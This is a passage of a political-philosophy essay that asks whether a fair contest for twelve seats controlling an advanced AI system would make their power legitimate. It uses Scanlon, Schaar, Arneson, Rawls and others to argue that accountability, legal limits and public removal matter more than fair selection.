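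Accountability to one country's legislature would still leave out most of the people affected. Neither a farmer in Kenya whose bank uses the system nor anyone not yet born has a vote in the United States. Bai's doubts about elected governments apply here, since voters might be willing to use AI at the farmer's expense. But the farmer would be no better off under twelve people who answered to nobody, because he couldn't remove them either. He would gain more from limits on what the controllers may do to people abroad, and from a court or international body he could complain to.

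## Whether fair equality of opportunity is the right standard for this power

The twelve winners of the fair contest lack legitimacy mainly because they are accountable to nobody, and a rule about who gets a position can't make them accountable. This isn't necessarily a problem for defenders of equality of opportunity, because the better defences don't claim that equality of opportunity alone can justify an inequality. Scanlon calls it an independent requirement, which an inequality must meet in addition to being justified in some other way.

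### Scanlon's three-level test

Scanlon starts from a complaint. Someone objects that other people have an advantage she lacks, and a satisfactory answer has to support three claims:

1. Institutional justification: it is justified to have an institution that creates this kind of inequality.
2. Procedural fairness: the process that gave the advantage to others was fair.
3. Substantive opportunity: nobody wronged her by leaving her without the qualifications to do better in that process.

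Suppose a nurse whose hospital depends on the twelve's AI system asks why they decide what the hospital may use it for. The twelve can reply that the selectors were accurate and unbiased, which establishes procedural fairness. The twelve did nothing to earn their talents, but on the weak reading of "morally arbitrary" that doesn't make it unfair to select for talent.

They can also say that she had the same schooling and care as they did. Substantive opportunity requires a little more. If she grew up believing that women don't run computer systems, they can't answer her complaint by saying that she could have won a seat by trying harder. On Scanlon's account, her failure to try weakens her complaint only if society gave her good enough conditions to discover her talents and take an interest in using them. The fair contest can meet this requirement too, if equal care includes equal encouragement.

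Neither the contest nor the schooling supplies an institutional justification. Scanlon mentions several forms it might take: an inequality might result from people using their property rights, give people what they deserve, or have good enough effects. The twelve never owned the power they received, and their skill doesn't entitle them to rule as a reward, so they have to justify their power by its effects. They have a reasonable case up to a point, because somebody must decide when a dangerous model is safe to release, and everyone is better off if that person understands the model. But this justifies only as much authority as the job needs. The twelve would also have to show that people do better because no outside body can remove or overrule them, even after counting the harms of unchecked power, and nothing in the description of the contest shows this.

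A company can't provide the justification just by announcing a purpose. Scanlon considers Dworkin's example of a state law school in the 1940s. The school might have said that it existed to train lawyers who would help the state's economy, and that black graduates wouldn't help because no firm would hire them. Scanlon replies that what matters is whether the institution, with its inequalities, is actually justified, not whether the people running it think it is. The same test applies to an AI company, whatever its mission statement says.

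Fair selection also depends on institutional justification. For Scanlon, merit is whatever qualities the holders of a position need for it to produce the benefits that justify it. If the seats exist to protect the public, the twelve ablest candidates may not be the twelve who would earn the company the most. Selectors who don't know what purpose justifies the seats can be consistent and unprejudiced, but they can't know whether they are selecting on merit.

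The economist James Buchanan, usually considered a libertarian, cared about substantive opportunity because he thought that when there is "only one game in town", everyone must have a fair chance of playing it. Scanlon finds this reason revealing. It led Buchanan to favour good public schools and limits on inheritance. His argument is persuasive for the job market, which most people have to enter and where most of them find some place, but less so for twelve seats. Among 12 million adults, the average chance of winning one is one in a million, and doubling a poor child's chance would hardly change her prospects. Rawls's argument that people shut out of good positions lose the fulfilment of exercising their skill has the same weakness here, since almost everyone will miss these positions under any rules. But everyone has to live with what the twelve decide, and people who can't leave a game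 have at least as strong a claim to a say in its rules as to a chance of winning.

### Schaar and the "oligarchy of merit"

The American political theorist John Schaar thought that equality of opportunity was itself a threat to democracy. In an essay of 1967, "Equality of Opportunity, and Beyond", he warned that it would produce an "oligarchy of merit". Crittenden, in *Equal Opportunity* (1970), sets out Schaar's case and replies to it. The part that concerns power comes to this:

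1. Equality of opportunity accepts the positions that a society already has and the talents it already prizes.
2. People differ in those talents, so the gifted will win the positions even when conditions are equal.
3. The positions carry power over other people.
4. Therefore, the more consistently a society applies the principle, the more power it gives to the gifted.

Schaar imagines ten people running a mile. Nine are overweight, middle-aged or disabled, and the tenth holds the world record. They all run under the same rules, but Schaar thinks it absurd to say that they have an equal opportunity to win. Crittenden answers that equal opportunity means that people with the same capacity have the same chance, and that those with less can do as well as their capacity allows. It was never meant to cancel differences in ability. That seems right about races, but if the winner also got to command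 the other nine for life, they would have grounds for complaint even if the rules and training had been equal.

Crittenden's better reply concerns the third step. Whether equal opportunity leads to rule by the gifted depends on a society's other beliefs and institutions. Where people believe that political authority ultimately belongs to everyone, or that nobody can be an expert at making political decisions, technical skill won't be the main test for political office. A country can therefore have open competition for jobs in engineering and medicine without letting the winners govern. But the fair contest removes this safeguard, because no outside body can overrule the twelve. Crittenden also concedes that real power may be passing to a few experts, though he blames technological society in general, not the principle of equal opportunity. His reply shows that the principle doesn't by itself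 lead to rule by the ablest, but not that it can prevent such rule.

According to Reiner, in *Rediscovering our Roots*, Schaar redefined equality of opportunity as the right to become unequal, but he also thought the campaign for material equality was a dead end and believed that every talent has its natural aristocrats. He wanted citizens to work out together what their society should aim at. He was dissatisfied even with elections, which he saw as a kind of monarchy by vote combined with rule by managers. By that standard, hardly any large country has ever had legitimate politics, and many people who share his fear of oligarchy will think he asks too much. Still, his complaint identifies a limit to improving the contest, because a fairer route to the twelve seats gives the nurse no more say in what the system is for.

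The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a starker example in the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He describes a communist state in which party members enjoy all the political, social and economic privileges. The party admits people by competitive examination, and the top scorers are the best qualified for membership. This state satisfies formal equality of opportunity. If it also gave every child equal schooling and care, it would satisfy fair equality of opportunity. Yet the people who failed the examination would live under a party they could not join or vote out.

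A follower of Rawls can correctly object that this party violates the equal basic liberties, which outrank fair opportunity. But that objection relies on a different principle. Anyone who applied fair equality of opportunity alone would have to approve of the party, and of the fair contest for the same reason.

Arneson also gives the economic example of a society that forbids anyone to practise law, cut hair or drive a taxi without a state licence, and issues very few licences. Even if officials awarded the licences with perfect fairness, an unlicensed barber with willing customers could complain that the licensed barbers had an opportunity he lacked. If the twelve seats were the only lawful way to develop the most capable AI, an engineer who wanted to build a rival system could make the same complaint, even though she had been free to enter the contest. There may be good reasons to limit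 how many people build something dangerous, as there are with explosives, but holding a fair contest for the licences would not justify the limit.

### Arneson's objection to Rawls

Arneson also thinks that Rawls favours talented people at the expense of badly off ones by ranking fair opportunity above the difference principle. "Fairness to talent trumps fairness to the worst off in Rawls's system," he wrote in 1999. He traces this to a "norm of meritocracy", the idea that people who are born talented and develop their talents should have better prospects than others.

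A published reply, *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity*, distinguishes the idea that talented people should be rewarded for being talented from the idea that each position should go to the most suitable candidate. A society could accept the second without the first by appointing the best candidate to every job and paying everyone the same wage. Even utilitarians, who care only about total well-being, would normally want jobs to go to the best qualified, because doing so tends to make people better off. Alì, in *Fair Equality of Opportunity and the Place for Individual Merit*, likewise denies that Rawls's principle relies on an idea of merit independent of institutions.

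Scanlon also questions Arneson's apparent assumption that fair opportunity requires a society to pay for the advanced education of gifted people. He thinks it more natural to treat a university place in physics or law as an advantage in its own right, which some people may have only if giving it to them benefits the worst off. The special requirement of fair opportunity applies earlier, to childhood and basic schooling, which every child receives. On this view, an academy for future controllers of AI would need its own justification, and gifted people could not claim places in it merely because they were gifted.

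These replies work well for pay, but they depend on separating a job from its reward, which isn't possible when the job consists of power. A society can pay its best accountant the same as everyone else, but it can't appoint someone to a controlling position and withhold the control. If the position goes to the most suitable person, talent brings a larger share of power, even if nobody meant it as a reward. The only way to prevent this is to change how much the holder of the position can decide, and Rawls's rule about opportunity doesn't cover that.

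The published reply bases fair equality of opportunity on the ideal of citizens as free and equal, and uses Rawls's contrast between such citizens and slaves, whose claims don't count socially at all. Someone who accepts this basis has a reason to object when twelve people hold power that nobody else can check, since everyone else can hardly be their equal as a citizen. But this objection comes from the ideal, and it would hold even if fair equality of opportunity were fully satisfied.

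The reply also draws on the philosopher Thomas Pogge to soften Rawls's ranking. Fair opportunity might come first in a description of a perfectly just society without coming first in the order of reforms. A government facing severe poverty and a small flaw in equal opportunity could deal with the poverty first. In the case of AI, equalizing every child's chance of a controlling position would take decades, if it were possible at all, whereas a legislature could make the people who now hold those positions answerable much sooner. Someone who ranks fair opportunity very high as an ideal can therefore still want accountability first.

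### Whether Rawls has a better standard

Rawls's guarantee of the fair value of political liberty lets talent count, just as fair equality of opportunity does, though it seems a more suitable standard because it is about power. In section 36 of *A Theory of Justice*, it equalizes chances only among people who are "similarly endowed and motivated". Gomberg finds that Rawls almost always attaches the same condition when he says that fair opportunity requires equal prospects in life. If the twelve seats are political offices, the fair contest also satisfies the fair-value guarantee, since class made no difference to who won.

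The guarantee also covers influence over policy, but it has to concern people's chances before anyone takes office, because otherwise it would rule out representative government. Someone who narrowly loses a Senate election has far less influence than the winner, even if she is about as gifted and as keen. The same is true of the candidate who came thirteenth, so her lack of influence after the competition doesn't show that it violated the guarantee.

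Other parts of Rawls's first principle are a better standard for this power. In the same section he says that all citizens should have an equal right to take part in the process that makes the laws they must obey, and to determine its outcome. He gives authority over basic social policies to a representative body that voters elect for limited terms and that ultimately answers to them. He adds constitutional limits, such as a separation of powers and a bill of rights that courts enforce. None of these requirements depends on talent, and someone with no gift for politics has the same vote as a brilliant strategist. If the twelve are setting basic social policy when they decide who may use the most capable AI system, they violate these requirements no matter how they got their seats.

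They might answer that they only run a company, and Rawls doesn't require companies to hold elections. Like the comparison with a baker, this answer becomes less convincing as hospitals, courts and government offices come to depend on one system. Rawls's theory doesn't say where a business decision becomes a political one, so anyone who applies his first principle to AI companies has to draw that line.

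Rawls does allow one possible case for rule by the able. In section 37, he says that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes could be just on certain assumptions. He compares this to passengers letting a ship's captain steer because the captain knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. But he requires that people with less political liberty be able to accept the inequality because it better protects their other liberties, and a gain in income would not be enough.

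The twelve could try to meet this condition, for example by arguing that elected politicians would use the system for mass surveillance. This is probably their best case within Rawls's theory, and it might be a strong one in a country with a repressive government. They would still need to show that they want what the passengers want, and selectors find this kind of restraint the hardest quality to test. Mill's scheme was also much milder, since less educated voters generally kept a vote, while the public has no vote over the twelve.

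It might seem that the difference principle could license the seats if the twelve made everyone richer. Under Rawls's ordering it can't, if the seats infringe the political liberties. The question remains open only if the seats count as economic positions. The answer then depends on what we count as a benefit to the worst off. Here are some invented figures for that group:

| Arrangement | Income | Power | Total if both count equally | Total if power counts double |
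|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seats | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Seats that answer to nobody | 15 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Seats that the public can check | 14 | 4 | 18 | 22 |

If only income matters, seats whose holders answer to nobody are the best arrangement. If power matters as much as income, they are better than no seats but worse than seats that the public can check. If power matters twice as much as income, they are the worst of the three. Rawls includes power among the goods to be distributed but doesn't say how much weight it should have, so his principle doesn't determine how to rank the three arrangements.

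Gomberg gives a reason to doubt that more income could make up for the lost power. Some goods are positional: their value depends on how much other people have. People at the bottom who are given more things are still at the bottom. Power over others is positional in much the same way. The nurse may earn twice her old salary and still be unable to change a decision about her ward.

The figures also show why it isn't enough for the twelve to prove that everyone gains from having the seats. They would have to compare this arrangement with the best alternative, presumably the same system under public control. With both goods counting equally, unchecked seats would be justified only if public control cost the worst off more than 3 of their 15 units of income. That is possible, but under this test people's protection against unchecked power would depend on an economic forecast, which the twelve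 would be best placed to influence. The equal political liberties protect people without any forecast, so they are the better standard for this kind of power.

### What fair opportunity still adds

Suppose the public could remove the twelve and the law limited their powers, but only men could hold the seats. Public control would not make up for excluding women. Scanlon distinguishes two wrongs in this kind of exclusion. Passing over a better-qualified woman is procedurally unfair, just as passing over a better-qualified man for the selector's nephew would be. Excluding all women because people think them unfit for authority also marks them as inferior, which nepotism doesn't do. This second wrong affects even women who would never have wanted a seat.

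That gives fair opportunity a better basis in this case than either Buchanan's fair chance of playing or Rawls's fulfilment in skilled work. The published reply to Arneson uses the example of Jackie Robinson, who became the first black player in modern major league baseball in 1947. It argues that this advanced social justice even if it did nothing for the incomes of the poorest Americans. The major leagues had only a few hundred places, but barring black players from them had marked black Americans as a whole as inferior. Positions of control over advanced AI are even fewer and matter more, so excluding a race or a class from them would probably do more harm of this kind.

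Narrow recruitment may also lead to worse decisions, though perhaps not because it wastes talent, as people usually argue. Suppose again that the seats go to the ablest 12 of 12 million adults and that ability follows a bell curve. The cutoff is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If only the richest tenth could compete, and ability were spread among them as it is in everyone else, the cutoff would fall to about 4.26. The winners would still be in the top 1 in 100,000. The loss could matter in very difficult technical work, but it would not be disastrous.

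A group drawn entirely from one class may lack knowledge that is hard to get except through experience. Twelve people who have always had private doctors might not realize what happens to a public clinic when its AI system goes offline for a day. Mill argued that the interests of a class with no share in government are always in danger of being overlooked, even when no one has bad intentions. The fair contest would not automatically prevent this, because it selects for ability and gives everyone much the same upbringing. But Scanlon allows selectors to look beyond a narrow idea of merit when the purpose of a post requires it, as when a medical school gives weight to an applicant's willingness to work in the countryside. If the seats exist to serve the public, experience of the services the public depends on could count as a qualification.

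So there is a good case for keeping fair opportunity as a necessary condition of a just arrangement. The case that legitimacy also requires it is weaker. Senior judges in England come disproportionately from fee-paying schools. People conclude from this that the selection or the schools should change, but few conclude that the judges' rulings don't bind. An unfair appointment need not deprive the office of its authority. Exclusion by race or sex may do so if it is so complete that the people excluded could not accept the institution as theirs.

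Even as a condition of justice, fair opportunity is hard to apply across borders. Arneson notes that people usually apply it within one country. Hardly anyone objects if Austrian universities are open to all Austrians but closed to Chinese students, as long as Chinese universities are open to the Chinese. But a leading AI system affects people in many countries. A gifted child in Kenya may live with the decisions of twelve Americans without ever being eligible to compete with them. A global contest would be fair only if her schooling were as good as an American child's, which no government can arrange. She would probably gain more from having somewhere to complain than from such a contest, as would the Kenyan farmer whose bank uses the system.

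### Four changes to the fair contest

Each of the following changes leaves the rest of the contest as it was:

| Change | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves | Is opportunity still fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winners earn an average wage | Undeserved talent brings wealth | Nobody can check their power | Yes |
| Seats go by lot among the qualified | Winners think they have earned the right to rule | Nobody can check their power | Disputed |
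| The law divides and limits the winners' powers | One small group decides everything | The public can't choose or replace the holders | Yes |
| The public can remove the winners | The holders answer to nobody | They have wide discretion until the public acts | Yes |

The original contest is also fair by this standard, so three of the four changes don't affect whether the contest counts as fair. Yet the public's ability to remove the twelve makes a very large difference to whether their power is legitimate. A standard that is met equally well whether or not people can dismiss their rulers must leave out what matters most about power.

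Paying the holders an average wage puts the published reply to Arneson into practice, since the best candidates get the seats but earn no extra money for their talent. Their authority stays the same, though, and choosing them could even become slightly riskier. When a post pays badly, the people who still compete for it want something else from it. Some will want to serve the public, but others will want power for its own sake, and selectors can't easily tell them apart.

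The seats could be filled by lottery, as Sandel suggests for university places. This would make the holders less conceited and stop anyone from rigging the final choice for a friend. Scanlon finds such favoritism difficult for his own account. If many candidates are equally qualified and all the posts go to friends of the people in power, the posts still serve their purpose, yet the candidates passed over seem to have a complaint, which a lottery would answer.

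Whether a lottery respects equality of opportunity depends on how well selectors can rank the candidates. Arneson says that a lottery violates the formal rule if a feasible test of merit could have separated the candidates, but not if they are equally qualified or if separating them would cost too much. In the fair contest, selectors measure ability without error, so a lottery would break the rule. In real life, they could rarely rank the leading candidates for restraint or judgement, so a lottery among them might well satisfy it. Either way, the holders would have the same power over everyone else. Short terms would spread that power a little more widely. If 2,000 people qualified and twelve served each year without repeating, 480 of them, or 24 percent, would have a turn within forty years. Those who qualified would take turns ruling and being ruled, somewhat as the citizens of ancient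 Athens did when they filled most offices by lot, but everyone else would still only be ruled.

Dividing and limiting the powers does more to address the power itself. Suppose that four of the twelve decide how to train the system, four decide when to release it and four decide who has access. A law forbids them to cut off hospitals or to help one political party, and a court enforces it. The hospital no longer has to stay on good terms with the people who supply it, so the objection about domination is much weaker. But the holders still choose the system's aims within those limits, and their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose for everyone. They also came through the same contest, so they may share the same blind spots or privately agree on what to do. And without a court outside the group to enforce the limits, the holders would be restrained only by their own promises.

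Letting the public remove the holders makes them answerable, but much depends on how often people can do so and what the holders can do in the meantime. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality gives important reasons to prefer elected government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but also makes it problematic for elected officials to rule as they see fit between elections. This is a milder version of Schaar's complaint about monarchy by vote. What holders can do before they are removed matters more for AI than for most policies, because some decisions about AI can't be reversed. A new government can repeal a tax, but once a company has published a model for anyone to download, dismissing those responsible won't bring back the copies.

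Legal limits and public removal therefore work better together than separately. Limits can forbid acts that no later vote could undo, and voters can replace holders who stay within the limits but use their discretion badly. The contest would be a good way to find candidates to replace them.
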